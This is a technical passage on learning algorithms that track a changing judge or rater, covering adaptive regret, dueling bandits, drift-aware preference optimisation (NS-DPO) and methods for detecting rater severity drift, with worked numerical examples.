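Besbes and colleagues' method of restarting every Δ rounds suits a learner that adjusts a model instead of choosing from a list.

A change in the middle of a block is the worst case. Suppose follow-the-leader restarts every 800 rounds, and the judge changes halfway through the block that runs from round 5,601 to round 6,400. Brief answers lead by 400 at that point, so the learner keeps giving them and loses the remaining 400 rounds. With blocks of Δ rounds, a single change causes this learner up to about Δ/2 losses.

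The regret from relearning depends on how noisy the judge is. If each block of Δ rounds has a regret of about √Δ, the total over 10,000 rounds is about 10,000/√Δ.

| Rounds between restarts | Total cost of relearning | Largest delay after one change |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 50 |
| 400 | 500 | 200 |
| 1,600 | 250 | 800 |

No row is best for every judge, and a developer has to pick one before knowing how the judge will behave.

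### Copies with different starting points

A learner that doesn't know when the standard will move can run many copies of the same algorithm, each started at a different time. Whenever the standard moves, some copy will start soon afterwards, and it won't have learned from judgments made under the old standard. A master algorithm learns how much weight to give each copy.

Starting a copy in every round and keeping them all would give 10,000 copies by the end and about 50 million updates. Daniely and colleagues reduce both numbers with geometric intervals. For each length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, they divide the rounds into consecutive intervals of that length, with the first interval of length 2^k starting at round 2^k. Each copy runs for one interval, and a new copy replaces it for the next interval of the same length.

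Every round from 2^k onwards belongs to exactly one interval of length 2^k, so the number of active copies in round t is the number of powers of 2 up to t. Round 10,000 has 14 active copies, one for each power of 2 from 1 to 8,192.

These intervals can also cover any stretch exactly. For the last 4,000 rounds of the running example, the cover has 11 pieces:

- six that get longer, with lengths 1, 2, 4, 8, 128 and 2,048;
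- five that get shorter, with lengths 1,024, 512, 256, 16 and 1.

Orabona gives the proof that this pattern always works. Because the lengths at least double and then at least halve, the longest pieces account for most of the regret. If each piece's regret is the square root of its length, the total here is about 139. A copy that happened to start at round 6,001 would have a regret of 63, so not knowing when the standard will move multiplies the regret by about 2.2, before counting the master's own mistakes.

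The master in Daniely and colleagues' method works as follows:

1. When a copy starts on an interval of length L, it receives a weight of 1/√L, or ½ if that is smaller.
2. In each round, the master picks one active copy at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and uses that copy's choice.
3. It then multiplies each copy's weight by 1 + r/√L, again with ½ in place of 1/√L if that is smaller. Here r is the master's loss minus the copy's loss, so copies that do better than the master gain weight.
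4. When an interval ends, its copy drops out.

Copies on short intervals start with more weight and their weights change faster, which helps the master react quickly. Copies on long intervals need more evidence before they hold most of the weight.

The master works even when losses are not convex, as long as they lie between 0 and 1 and it receives the loss of every active copy. Its regret relative to each copy is then small, whatever model the copy uses, including a neural network. The guarantee against the best fixed choice also requires the copies themselves to have low static regret, which nobody has proved for neural networks in general.

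These bounds have large constants. On the last 4,000 rounds of the running example, Daniely and colleagues' bound is above 20,000, more than five times the maximum possible loss. *Improved Strongly Adaptive Online Learning using Coin Betting* (2016) uses a different master whose regret grows with √(τ log T) instead of √τ·log T. A later version with the same rate, in *Minimizing Dynamic Regret and Adaptive Regret Simultaneously* (Zhang, Lu and Yang, 2020), has a bound of about 3,970, barely below the maximum of 4,000. That bound is more useful in a run of a million rounds, where it limits regret to about 22,600 on any stretch of 100,000. Fixed share, tuned for stretches of up to 4,000 rounds, has a bound of about 141 in the running example. For a short list of options, a developer with even a rough idea of how often the judge changes is probably better off with fixed share.

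### From every stretch to the whole run

Low regret on every stretch also limits dynamic regret, where the benchmark may change in every round. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Regret of Strongly Adaptive Methods*, prove this with the variation V, the total change in the losses from round to round:

1. Split the run into blocks. In a block of τ rounds, the learner's regret against the best fixed choice is at most its strongly adaptive regret for length τ.
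2. Compare that fixed choice with the best choice in each round. The choice that was best when the block began may have become worse by V, and some other choice may have become better by V, where V is the variation within the block. So the original choice is never more than 2V behind.
3. The dynamic regret in the block is therefore at most the strongly adaptive regret plus 2τV.

With equal blocks and a strongly adaptive regret of about √τ, the total is at most about T/√τ + 2τV_T. This is the same expression as for scheduled restarts, so it gives the same rate, V_T^(1/3)·T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. But here only the proof uses the blocks, not the learner, so the bound holds for the best division and nobody has to guess the variation in advance.

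The blocks don't have to be the same length either. In the running example, the proof can place a boundary at round 6,000. The losses don't change within either block, so the variation term is zero and the bound is √6,000 + √4,000, or about 141, ignoring constants and logarithms. With equal blocks, the rate gives about 464.

Zhang, Lu and Yang describe dynamic regret as a global measure and adaptive regret as a local one, because the first lets the benchmark move over the whole run and the second holds it fixed on each stretch. They used adaptive regret to derive a bound of order T^(2/3)·P_T^(1/3), where T is the number of rounds and P_T is the path length, the total distance the benchmark moves. This is worse than Ader's √(T(1 + P_T)). If a benchmark moves a total distance of 1 at a steady pace over a million rounds, the first expression is 10,000 and the second about 1,400. When the benchmark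 never stops moving, no way of dividing the run into stretches removes the problem. Zhang, Lu and Yang leave open whether one measure is more fundamental for convex losses in general.

They do show that a single learner can have both guarantees, and they give two algorithms. One, called AOD, runs gradient descent on a slightly different set of intervals, with smaller steps on longer ones. When an interval ends, the next copy of the same length starts from the last copy's position, and only its weight is reset. The copies of one length therefore form a continuous run of gradient descent with a constant step size, which can follow a slowly moving target. Resetting the weights lets the master shift quickly between copies. For the running example, AOD's dynamic regret bound is about 2,080 with all constants included, nearly five times Ader's, because AOD also provides a guarantee for each stretch.

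AOD requires the length of the run in advance, but the other algorithm, AOA, does not. AOA runs a full copy of Ader on each geometric interval to track movement within it, and the master chooses between intervals. This limits dynamic regret on every stretch of the run as well as over the whole run. Each copy of Ader contains several copies of gradient descent with different step sizes, so AOA needs 64 copies of gradient descent at round 10,000.

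### A judge swap

A developer who replaces an AI judge knows the date, so the obvious method is to restart on that day, or at least to give recent scores much more weight. The problem is harder when a provider changes a hosted judge without notice.

With two answer styles to choose from, fixed share responds to the change within about 70 rounds, as above. By round 6,016, eight of the 13 active geometric copies have started since the change. By round 6,144, only one copy from before the change remains, and it will run until round 8,191. The master can adapt before that copy ends, because the copy loses weight whenever it does worse than the master. How quickly a learner on a fixed restart schedule adapts depends on luck, since the change may come just before a restart or in the middle of a block.

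### Slow tightening

Suppose instead that the standard is a number, such as the score an answer needs to pass, and that it rises a little every round.

In the earlier example with noise of 1 and a drift of 0.001 per round, the learner did best by averaging the last 100 labels, with an error of about 0.150. The geometric lengths include 64 and 128, which give errors of 0.157 and 0.152. If the drift is ten times slower, the best window is about 460 labels, and one copy has length 512. So the set includes a copy of nearly ideal length, and nobody has to estimate the drift. The main complication is that a copy has few labels at the start of its interval, so the master has to rely on other copies until that copy has more.

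Fixed share is a poor match because it needs a list of options. A developer could divide the scale into ten levels, and a standard that climbs from the lowest to the highest would switch nine times. The regret bound is about 690, and the learner would also incur some extra loss whenever the true standard lay between two levels.

### A daily fatigue cycle

Suppose that on each of ten days, raters prefer brief answers for the first 600 rounds and thorough ones for the last 400. The evidence that fatigue shifts raters' preferences at all is weak, but such a cycle is a useful test because old standards return.

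Restarting every morning doesn't help follow-the-leader. Each day brief answers build up a lead of 600, and the remaining 400 rounds are too few to overturn it. The learner loses 400 times a day, or 4,000 times in total, the same as if it had never restarted. Restarting every 200 rounds would work well, but only because both changes happen to fall on a restart.

Fixed share does better, with a regret bound of about 870 when its settings suit 19 switches. But it keeps no record that thorough answers won yesterday evening, and it returns the same small share of weight to every option. This hardly matters with two options, but if there are 1,000 and the raters only ever prefer two of them, most of the returned weight goes to options that have never been any good.

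Bousquet and Warmuth's remedy is to let the second update draw on all past weights, an approach that Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues include in their general analysis. Suppose the returned weight is divided according to the average of those past weights. After a few days, thorough answers receive roughly a third of it, over 300 times their share under an equal division among 1,000 options. At a learning rate of 0.35, this larger share saves about 17 rounds each time an old favourite returns. That happens 18 times in the ten days, which saves about 300 rounds in total.

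Remembering earlier standards therefore works better than restarting when standards recur and finding the right option from scratch is slow. It helps less when there are only a few options, and not at all when a standard is new. The geometric copies have no such memory. Copies that span whole days favour brief answers, which win 60% of the rounds, while copies that last less than a day end before the same hour returns.

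If the developer knows what drives the cycle, a simpler solution is to show it to the learner as context, which Daniely and colleagues' setting allows before each choice. If the learner can see how long the rater has been working, "brief early in the shift, thorough later" is one fixed strategy that never loses. Static regret is then an adequate measure, and the learner has no changes to track.

### The cost of keeping copies

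Fourteen copies need little memory or computation if each is a small statistical model. But 14 copies of a language model with 100 billion parameters take up 2.8 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Training them requires considerably more memory, and every copy has to be trained on every round.

Developers can lower the regret bound by running more copies at once. For exp-concave losses, such as squared error over a limited range, the 2017 paper by Zhang and colleagues uses numbers in base K to set how long each copy runs. With K = 2, at most 13 copies run at once in the first 9,999 rounds, and it takes seven in succession to cover the last 4,000 rounds of the running example. With K = 10, up to 36 can run at once, but five in succession cover the same 4,000 rounds, which lowers the regret bound. *Online Linear Regression in Dynamic Environments via Discounting* (2024) combines different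 starting times with different rates of discounting old data. It uses on the order of log² T copies, but unlike earlier strongly adaptive methods, it doesn't assume that the data stay within known limits.

The amount of judging can matter as much as the amount of computation. The basic master needs the loss of every active copy, so a judge might have to score 14 answers to each question. Orabona's version needs only one gradient, taken at the weighted average of the copies' choices, which it passes to every copy. That works if the average is a sensible choice. Averaging the parameters of 14 neural networks may not produce a sensible network, and an average of 14 written answers has no obvious meaning.

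Showing the judge one answer per round would require the least judging, but Daniely and colleagues prove that strong adaptivity is then impossible. Suppose option A always has a loss of 0.5 and option B always has a loss of 1. A learner whose total regret over a million rounds is at most 1,000 can try B about 2,000 times, so there must be a stretch of 250 rounds in which it has at least an even chance of never trying B. If B's loss fell to zero for just those rounds, the learner would probably miss the change, and its expected regret on the stretch would be at least 62. A strongly adaptive bound would be of order √250, or about 16, and the gap widens on longer runs.

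A second score per round is enough to change this. *Adaptive Regret for Bandits Made Possible* (2024) reports that most earlier methods query about log T losses per round and that Lu and Hazan had reduced this to about log log T. It proves that two queries per round give a regret of about √τ on every stretch of τ rounds, up to logarithmic factors. An AI judge would then produce twice as many scores, instead of 14 times as many. Two queries do not remove the need to train multiple copies.

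A developer who cannot afford to train several large models could use fixed share to choose among a few frozen ones, such as saved earlier versions. The system would be limited to what those versions can do, but keeping each one would require only storage and no further training. If an earlier judge's standard returned, a version that suited it would still be available.

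## What can be guaranteed when the overseer only compares answers?

Many developers show a judge two answers and record which one it prefers, without asking for a score. A learner with only these comparisons can still follow a changing judge, and the best regret rates for this match those for a learner that sees one numerical score per round. Unlike that learner, however, it can ignore changes too small to matter only under extra conditions. For language models, the theory covers much less, and most of the evidence comes from simulated drift.

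### Duels and the Condorcet winner

Researchers call this problem a dueling bandit. Suppose a developer has K = 10 frozen versions of a system and wants to use whichever one the judge currently likes best. In each round t, the learner picks two versions, i_t and j_t, shows the judge an answer from each, and sees only which answer the judge prefers.

The preference matrix P_t holds the probability P_t(i, j) that the judge prefers option i to option j in round t. The gap δ_t(i, j) = P_t(i, j) − ½ is positive if i usually wins. A Condorcet winner, a*_t, is an option that no other option beats more than half the time. There may not be one, for example if a judge usually prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Most of the guarantees below assume that every round has a winner, which may change between rounds.

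Dynamic regret compares both of the options shown with the current winner:

Dynamic regret = Σ ½[δ_t(a*_t, i_t) + δ_t(a*_t, j_t)], for t = 1, …, T.

A round costs at most ½, so the maximum over 10,000 rounds is 5,000.

In the running example, where the judge switches from preferring brief answers to preferring thorough ones after round 6,000, a learner that shows two brief answers every time has a regret of 2,000. It also cannot detect the switch, because a duel between two brief answers gives no information about thorough ones. A learner that shows one of each can always detect which the judge prefers, but the losing answer adds ¼ to its regret every round, for a total of 2,500.

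The best approach is to test the other style occasionally. Testing once every 100 rounds adds about 25 to the regret over the run, and the learner detects the change about 50 rounds late on average, which adds another 25. This works so well because the judge in the example is never inconsistent. With a noisy judge, one test is weak evidence, and with ten options there are more pairs to test.

### Rates for sudden and gradual change

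Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, treat each duel as a contest between two players. Their algorithm, DEX3.S, repeats four steps:

1. Each player keeps a weight for every option and picks one at random, mostly in proportion to the weights.
2. The judge compares the two picks. The player whose option wins gets a reward of 1, and the other gets 0.
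3. Each player divides its reward by the probability with which it picked that option, then raises the option's weight accordingly. A win for an option picked 5% of the time counts 20 times, which makes up for how rarely the player tries it.
4. Each player adds a small share of its total weight to every option, as in fixed share.

Both players drift towards the Condorcet winner, because it is the one choice that the other player cannot usually beat.

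If the benchmark uses one fixed option in each of S stretches, the regret is of order √(SKT). For K = 10, T = 10,000 and S = 5 (four changes), that is about 707 before constants and logarithms. For gradual change, the rate is V_T^(1/3)·K^(1/3)·T^(2/3), where V_T is the sum over rounds of the largest change in any entry of the matrix from one round to the next. This gives 1,000 for V_T = 1 and about 1,710 for V_T = 5.

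Saha and Gupta also prove that no algorithm can have a better rate in either case. In their hard instances, one option beats every other by a small margin, and a decoy beats everything except that option. Each stretch has a new, randomly chosen winner, so the learner has to search again.

For a guarantee that holds with 95% probability, the logarithms multiply 707 by about 15, and the result is more than twice the maximum possible regret. Even if the unstated constant is 1, the run has to last about 60,000 rounds before the bound falls below that maximum. The rates are therefore more useful for showing how regret grows than for predicting its size in a particular project.

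To achieve √(SKT), the developer also has to know S and use it to set the algorithm's parameters. Otherwise, the guarantee becomes S·√(KT), or about 1,581 in the example. The gradual rate likewise requires knowing V_T in advance. In Saha and Gupta's simulations, an older algorithm with only a static guarantee did nearly as well as DEX3.S under drift, so the benefit may be smaller in practice than in theory.

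### What ANACONDA no longer assumes

Kleine Buening and Saha designed ANACONDA for a developer who doesn't know how often the judge will change. It also has a guarantee that depends only on how often the winner changes, S^CW. In one of their examples, option 1 beats two others 55% of the time, while the preference between those two reverses every round. Over 10,000 rounds, the preference matrix changes 9,999 times but the winner stays the same.

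ANACONDA works in episodes:

1. It shows random pairs from a set of options that are still in contention.
2. It drops an option once another has beaten it by too much over any stretch of the episode.
3. At random times, it brings back all the dropped options for a replay of 2, 4, 8 or more rounds. In a round that comes n rounds into the episode, a replay of m rounds starts with probability 1/√(mn). After 1,000 rounds, a 64-round replay has a chance of about 1 in 250 of starting.
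4. When no option is left in contention, it starts a new episode.

Replays are necessary because an option can become the winner after the learner has stopped showing it. Frequent short replays catch large changes quickly, while rarer long ones can detect smaller changes.

ANACONDA's regret is of order K·√((S^CW + 1)T). With ten options, four changes of winner and 10,000 rounds, that is about 2,236, which is worse than the 1,581 that DEX3.S guarantees without knowing S. The two bounds can be compared because Saha and Gupta's theorem for DEX3.S holds for any benchmark sequence, including the sequence of winners. ANACONDA has the better rate only if the judge goes through more stable stretches than there are options. With ten options and 50 stretches over a million rounds, the regret is about 71,000 for ANACONDA and 158,000 for DEX3.S.

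ANACONDA's bound also contains the cube of log T. With ten options and four changes, and again assuming a constant of 1, the bound falls below the maximum possible regret only for runs of about a trillion rounds or more.

### Significant shifts

Even a change of winner can do little harm. If a new version beats the old favourite 51% of the time, a learner that keeps choosing the old one loses only 0.01 per round. Ideally, a guarantee would depend only on changes that the learner has to respond to.

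An option has significant regret on a stretch of n rounds if its gaps to the current winner add up to at least √(Kn), where K is the number of options. With ten options and 1,000 rounds, the threshold is 100, or an average gap of 0.1. With ten options, a reversal that lasts fewer than about 40 rounds is too short to reach its threshold. A significant shift occurs once every option has had significant regret on some stretch since the last such shift. Until then, there is at least one option that a learner could have used throughout without much harm.

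Suk and Agarwal (2023), in *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, ask whether a learner can achieve a regret of order √(K·L̃·T), where L̃ is the number of significant shifts, without knowing L̃. They report that this is possible with numerical scores. With comparisons, the answer depends on two conditions. Suppose i beats j and j beats k:

- Strong stochastic transitivity (SST) requires i's gap over k to be at least as large as the larger of the other two gaps.
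- The stochastic triangle inequality (STI) requires it to be no larger than their sum.

For example, if i beats j by 0.1 and j beats k by 0.2, then i must beat k by at least 0.2 and at most 0.3. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies both conditions.

| What the developer can assume about the judge | Can a learner track significant shifts? |
|---|---|
| A Condorcet winner exists in every round | No |
| SST only | No |
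| STI only | No |
| SST and STI | Yes |

### Two raters with opposite tastes

The impossibility proof needs only three options. Suppose two raters compare brief, medium and detailed answers, and a coin flip decides who judges each round. The first rater always prefers brief answers to detailed ones, but prefers brief to medium only 50.1% of the time, and medium to detailed just as often. The second rater has the same preferences in reverse.

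Medium answers trail the winner by only 0.001 in every round, or 10 in total over 10,000 rounds, so they are a safe choice and there are no significant shifts. Brief answers trail by ½ whenever the second rater is judging, for a total of about 2,500, and detailed answers do just as badly.

But the learner sees only wins and losses, and every duel looks like a fair coin toss. Brief answers beat detailed ones half the time because the two raters cancel out, while medium answers win half their duels because the raters have little preference either way. If the learner chooses medium answers, it does badly in a world where medium and detailed have swapped roles, yet its data would be identical there. Suk and Agarwal conclude that every algorithm has a regret of at least T/8 in some such world, or 1,250 here. With three options and no significant shifts, the rate √(KT) would be about 173.

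This is consistent with the earlier guarantees. The matrix and the winner both change in about half the rounds, which makes the bounds based on those changes too loose to guarantee anything.

These raters satisfy SST but not STI, because a gap of ½ is much larger than two gaps of 0.001 combined. A second construction satisfies STI but not SST. In every round, one option loses to both others by a tiny margin, while those two take turns winning every comparison between them. The first option always ranks last, but it is the safe choice because it never loses by much.

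Scores would solve the problem in the first example, because medium answers would always score close to the best. Recording who judged each round would also help, because the data would then show that each rater has a strong preference between the extremes and almost none in comparisons that involve a medium answer. Projects that pool anonymous labels from many raters lose this information.

### Why the two conditions are enough

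A learner cannot directly compare each option with the current winner, because it doesn't know which option that is. With scores, it can use any reliably good option as a yardstick. SST and STI make this possible for comparisons too. For any options b and c, they imply:

δ_t(a*_t, c) ≤ 2δ_t(a*_t, b) + δ_t(b, c)

So if b is close to the winner and c is close to b, then c must also be close to the winner. This fails in the two-rater example. When the first rater judges, with medium as b and detailed as c, the right-hand side is 0.003 and the left-hand side is ½.

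In every round, Suk and Agarwal's algorithm, METASWIFT, compares a candidate option with a random option still in contention. If some option would have beaten the whole sequence of recent candidates by a large enough margin, it becomes the new candidate. The algorithm drops options that lose by too much to the candidates, and tests dropped options again in random replays. The inequality ensures that an option with large regret against the winner eventually loses by a large margin to the candidates during a well-timed replay. SST ensures that an option that loses by a large margin to the candidates loses by at least as much to the winner, so a new episode almost certainly means that a significant shift has occurred.

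Because one side of each duel is always the candidate, the learner has to estimate only K comparisons at a time instead of roughly K². The rate therefore grows with the square root of the number of options, √K, rather than with K. With ten options and four significant shifts over 10,000 rounds, the rate is again about 707, but this time the learner doesn't need to know about the shifts in advance. ANACONDA's rate under the same conditions is about 2,236.

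Suk and Agarwal also ran a small simulation with ten options and 50,000 rounds, and averaged the results over 50 trials. Each option beat the option ranked just below it two-thirds of the time, and each change shuffled the ranking.

| Algorithm | Regret with no changes | Regret with four changes |
|---|---|---|
| METASWIFT | 3,048 | 3,346 |
| ANACONDA | 4,863 | 5,331 |
| Interleaved filtering, which assumes a fixed judge | 140 | 14,142 |
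| Random pairs | 18,688 | 18,684 |

METASWIFT has about 2,900 more regret than interleaved filtering if the judge never changes, and about 10,800 less if it changes four times. If these are the only two possibilities, METASWIFT has lower expected regret when the chance of four changes is above about 21%.

### Older labels in language model training

All these results concern a short list of options. A language model can produce far too many answers for a learner to keep a weight for each, and developers often train it on a fixed dataset of past comparisons, so the learner cannot choose which comparisons to request. If the judge changed during data collection, the older labels reflect a different standard from the newer ones.

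Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, propose a method for this problem called non-stationary direct preference optimisation, or NS-DPO, which they first released in 2024. It starts from a Bradley–Terry model whose rewards depend on time:

Probability that the judge prefers answer a to answer a′ in period t = σ(r(x, a, t) − r(x, a′, t))

Here x is the prompt, r is the reward, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a difference in reward into a probability. If the difference drifts from 1 to −1, the probability of preferring answer a falls from 73% to 27%.

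Ordinary direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, deriving the reward from the model's own probabilities instead. If π(a|x) is the probability that the model gives answer a to prompt x, and π_ref(a|x) is its value before training, the implied reward is τ·log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)), plus a term that is the same for every answer to x. The constant τ controls how close the model stays to its starting point. For each label, let h be the implied reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. DPO minimises the sum of −log σ(h) over all labels, with equal weight on each.

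NS-DPO multiplies the loss term for a label from period t by γ^(T−t−1), where T is the present period and γ is between 0 and 1. Each term is still computed as if the label came from the current judge, but the weight limits the influence of old labels. With γ = 0.95, a label loses half its weight in about 13.5 periods. If the data cover 100 periods, labels from the first period have 0.6% of the weight of labels from the last.

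Suppose the data are spread evenly over the 100 periods and the judge changes once:

| First period with the new judge | Share of labels from the new judge | Share of weight with γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 93% |
| 66 | 35% | 84% |
| 81 | 20% | 65% |

In the last row, ordinary DPO would favor the old judge's preferences wherever the two judges disagree, because four-fifths of the labels came from the old judge. NS-DPO would favor the new judge's preferences by a small margin. A lower γ would reduce the lag but make the estimates noisier. At γ = 0.95, all 100 periods together have the same weight as about 20 recent periods at full weight.

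### The guarantee for NS-DPO

Son and colleagues bound the difference in expected reward between the trained model and the best available model in the present period. Unlike dynamic regret, this is a single gap at the end of training. Apart from logarithms and other factors, the bound is of order:

d·B_T^(1/2)·n^(−1/4)

Here n is the number of labels, d is the number of features that describe an answer, and B_T is a limit on how far the best parameters move over the T periods. If B_T stays the same, the developer needs 16 times as many labels to halve the bound.

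The bound shrinks only if B_T grows more slowly than √n. If the judge drifts at a constant rate and every period supplies the same number of labels, B_T grows in proportion to n, and the bound gets worse as the dataset grows. The bound is therefore most useful for a judge that changes and then settles.

The proof also covers only log-linear policies, in which training adjusts the weights on fixed features. A developer could build one by freezing a language model and training only a final layer, but developers normally train much more of the model. The developer must also know B_T, every period must contain enough labels, and the starting model must produce a wide enough range of answers.

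The theory sets γ to 1 − √(B_T/(dT)). In Son and colleagues' synthetic experiment, which has eight features, the best parameters move a total distance of about 3.1 over 101 periods, so the formula gives a γ of about 0.94. Final accuracy was similar for γ from 0.5 to 0.9, but lower values needed more training steps. A version that ignored labels older than a fixed cut-off reached similar accuracy, though more slowly.

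### Simulated drift

The larger experiments trained Llama-2-7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023. Son and colleagues created the drift in all three datasets themselves:

- For survey questions on global issues, they blended American opinions gradually into those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO's accuracy was above 60%, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO.
- For general prompts, they labelled the early data with one reward model, PairRM, and the later data with another, ArmoRM. This resembles the replacement of an AI judge.
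- For prompts that often ask for something harmful, they switched from labels that reward helpfulness to labels that reward safety. In a gradual version of this switch, NS-DPO was more than 10 percentage points more accurate than DPO.

Accuracy here is the share of test pairs where the trained model's implied reward is higher for the answer the current judge prefers. It does not measure whether the model writes better answers.

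NS-DPO outperformed methods that ignore time by up to about 20 points when the change came late and reversed most of the labels. It only matched DPO when there was no drift, and it had little advantage when the old and new judges disagreed on 70% of the labels or fewer. Judges may disagree far less than that when one replaces another in practice. In Zhang and Yang's comparison of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 as judges, the correlation between the two models' rankings implies that they disagreed on only about 7% of pairs. Discounting older labels may therefore make little difference after an ordinary upgrade, although some upgrades change the rankings far more.

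In the helpfulness-to-safety experiments with a sudden change, Son and colleagues set NS-DPO's γ with a formula that uses the date of the change, which a developer may not know. For a change at period 81, the formula gives about 0.76, which puts more than 99% of the weight on the new judge's labels. The experiments on the other two datasets used 0.95 throughout, so they are a better test of unannounced drift.

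Son and colleagues trained a version of DPO with the time period written into each prompt, which should in principle let the model learn how preferences depend on time. On the survey data, this version did not do meaningfully better than ordinary DPO.

### What later methods changed

Discounting weights labels only by their age, so it also fades labels about things that never changed. If a developer relaxes its standard on tone, NS-DPO gives less weight to old labels about safety as well. Several later methods try to avoid this. *LifeAlign* (2025) uses a memory of earlier preferences so that a language model can learn new ones without losing the old. *Beyond Static Models*, a 2026 survey, describes the general approach as combining a loss for current preferences with a penalty for departing from earlier aligned behaviour. However, this penalty also preserves any mistakes in the earlier behaviour.

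*PEARL* (2026) handles drift in which only some users' preferences have changed, and tries to forget selectively. In one of its simulations, 75% of users gradually reverse their preferences over three training epochs, then hold them fixed for the remaining seven. *PEARL* leaves out drift that continues at a constant rate, on the grounds that preferences settle in practice. This assumption may hold for changes in taste, but it would not fit a rater who becomes slightly stricter every week.

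*ATLAS* (2026) changes a different part of DPO: it updates the reference model π_ref during training instead of fixing it at the starting model. If the judge's standards move far enough, the penalty for leaving a fixed reference keeps the system from following them. Each update is subject to a check that can reject it. The paper proves that dynamic regret grows more slowly than T in a simplified Bradley–Terry setting with a finite list of actions, whereas a fixed reference can cause an error that grows in proportion to T. The proof leaves out the check and does not cover full language model training.

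Bradley–Terry models cannot represent a judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) allows such cycles and proves a regret bound for preferences that change at every step. However, the bound measures regret against one fixed policy, so it has the same weakness as static regret.

All the methods that train on a fixed dataset also depend on which comparisons it contains. *PREFER* (2026) studies a system that summarises product reviews and learns from feedback after each summary. When a simulated user's interest gradually shifted from one aspect of a product to another, the system's estimates followed with a lag. A version that chose review evidence partly at random recovered better than one that used a fixed rule, perhaps because the rule kept selecting evidence that suited the user's earlier interest. The same problem arises in the two-style duel, where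 a learner that shows only brief answers never detects that the judge has changed.

Evidence from real people is scarcer. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) collected participants' moral preferences over several sessions and trained models on their earlier answers. For participants with unstable preferences, the models' predictions got worse over time in three of four settings. If these participants had only been inconsistent, the models should have been about equally inaccurate at every later point. The rising error suggests that at least some preferences had changed, in which case giving less weight to older labels could help.

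## Did the system get worse, or did the judge change?

A system's average score depends on both its answers and the judge, so a fall in the average doesn't show whether the answers, the judge or both changed. Suppose the average is 0.70 in March and 0.60 in September, on a scale from 0 to 1. The answers may have got worse by 0.10, or the judge may have become stricter by 0.10. The answers may even have improved while the judge became much stricter. Collecting more September scores would measure the fall more precisely but would not identify its cause.

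The developer can separate the two by having the September judge score the March answers:

| | March judge | September judge |
|---|---|---|
| March answers | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| September answers | | 0.60 |

The March answers haven't changed, so apart from chance variation, the fall in their score from 0.70 to 0.58 must come from the judge. The September judge scores the September answers 0.02 higher than the March ones, so the system has improved slightly if the questions were equally hard in both months.

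### Old papers and new raters

When testing organisations reuse a question from an earlier test, they have current raters score a sample of the earlier papers and compare the new scores with the old ones. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022) describes this method, which is called trend scoring or trend rescoring. The same method works when one automated scoring engine replaces another.

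The choice of papers to rescore can make raters seem to have drifted when they haven't. Suppose 80% of papers get a 1 and 20% get a 2, and a second rater with the same standard gives a 2 to 60% of the papers that first got a 2 and to 10% of those that first got a 1. If the organisation rescores 50 papers from each group, their original average is 1.50. About 35 of the 100 papers would now get a 2, for an average of 1.35, so the raters would look stricter. This happens because high scores are partly luck, and the sample contains a much larger share of them than the original test did. With 80 papers that got a 1 and 20 that got a 2, the average would be 1.20 both times.

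Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, recommend comparing the current raters with the original raters separately for each original score. This requires a second score from the original raters on some papers. If the original raters gave a 2 again to 60% of the papers that first got a 2, and the current raters also give a 2 to 60% of such papers, there is no sign of drift, whatever the mix of papers in the sample. In a large simulation, tests of this kind raised false alarms in 1–2% of cases on average and detected 75–79% of the simulated changes. Ordinary paired tests limited false alarms only when the sample matched the original mix of scores.

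Matching the original mix of scores is not always practical. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US testing programme, combines matching with taking equal numbers of papers at each score, partly so that it has enough papers with rare scores to diagnose problems.

AI developers can make the same mistake. If a developer rescores only the answers that the old judge rated highest, the new judge will tend to look stricter even if both are equally strict. For a fair comparison, the developer needs repeat scores from the old judge, collected before it is replaced.

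### Quality and severity in one model

The many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool in educational measurement, estimates the quality of the items and the severity of the raters together. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, starts from a version in which each rater's severity can differ from one period to the next. The probability that rater r gives item j a score of k in period t is:

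P(k) = exp(Σ_{m=1}^{k} 1.7(θ_j − β_rt − d_m)) / Σ_{l=1}^{K} exp(Σ_{m=1}^{l} 1.7(θ_j − β_rt − d_m))

Here θ_j is the quality of item j, β_rt is the severity of rater r in period t, and d_m is the difficulty of moving from a score of m − 1 to m. Scores run from 1 to K, and 1.7 is a scaling constant.

Under this formula, the odds of a score of k rather than k − 1 are exp(1.7(θ_j − β_rt − d_k)). For an item with quality 1, a rater with severity 0 and a step difficulty of 0, they are about 5.5 to 1. If the rater's severity rises to 0.5, the odds fall to 2.3 to 1. They fall by the same amount if the item's quality drops to 0.5 instead, so you can't tell from a single score which one changed. But if several raters score the same items and one scores lower than the rest on nearly all of them, the model attributes the difference to that rater's severity.

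Older versions estimate the severity in each period separately. Uto adds the assumption that it is probably close to the previous value:

β_rt ~ N(β_r,t−1, σ_r)

In this model, the new severity follows a normal distribution centred on the old one, with standard deviation σ_r. σ_r is larger for raters who drift more. The model is Markov, meaning that each value depends directly only on the one before.

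In simulations, this assumption reduced the typical error in the severity estimates from 0.244 to 0.165 when every rater scored every essay, and from 0.401 to 0.277 when only two raters scored each essay. The benefit is larger when data are scarce because the estimates then rely more on the previous period. However, Uto generated the data from the same model, which makes this a favourable test.

Uto also had ten raters score 134 essays over four days and told five others to score in particular ways. The rater told to become gradually stricter had estimated severities of −1.19, −1.06, 0.08 and 0.32 on the four days. σ_r was between 0.33 and 0.72 for the three raters told to change their severity. It was between 0.10 and 0.17 for eight of the ten ordinary raters, but 0.37 for another, who drifted about as much as one of the raters told to change.

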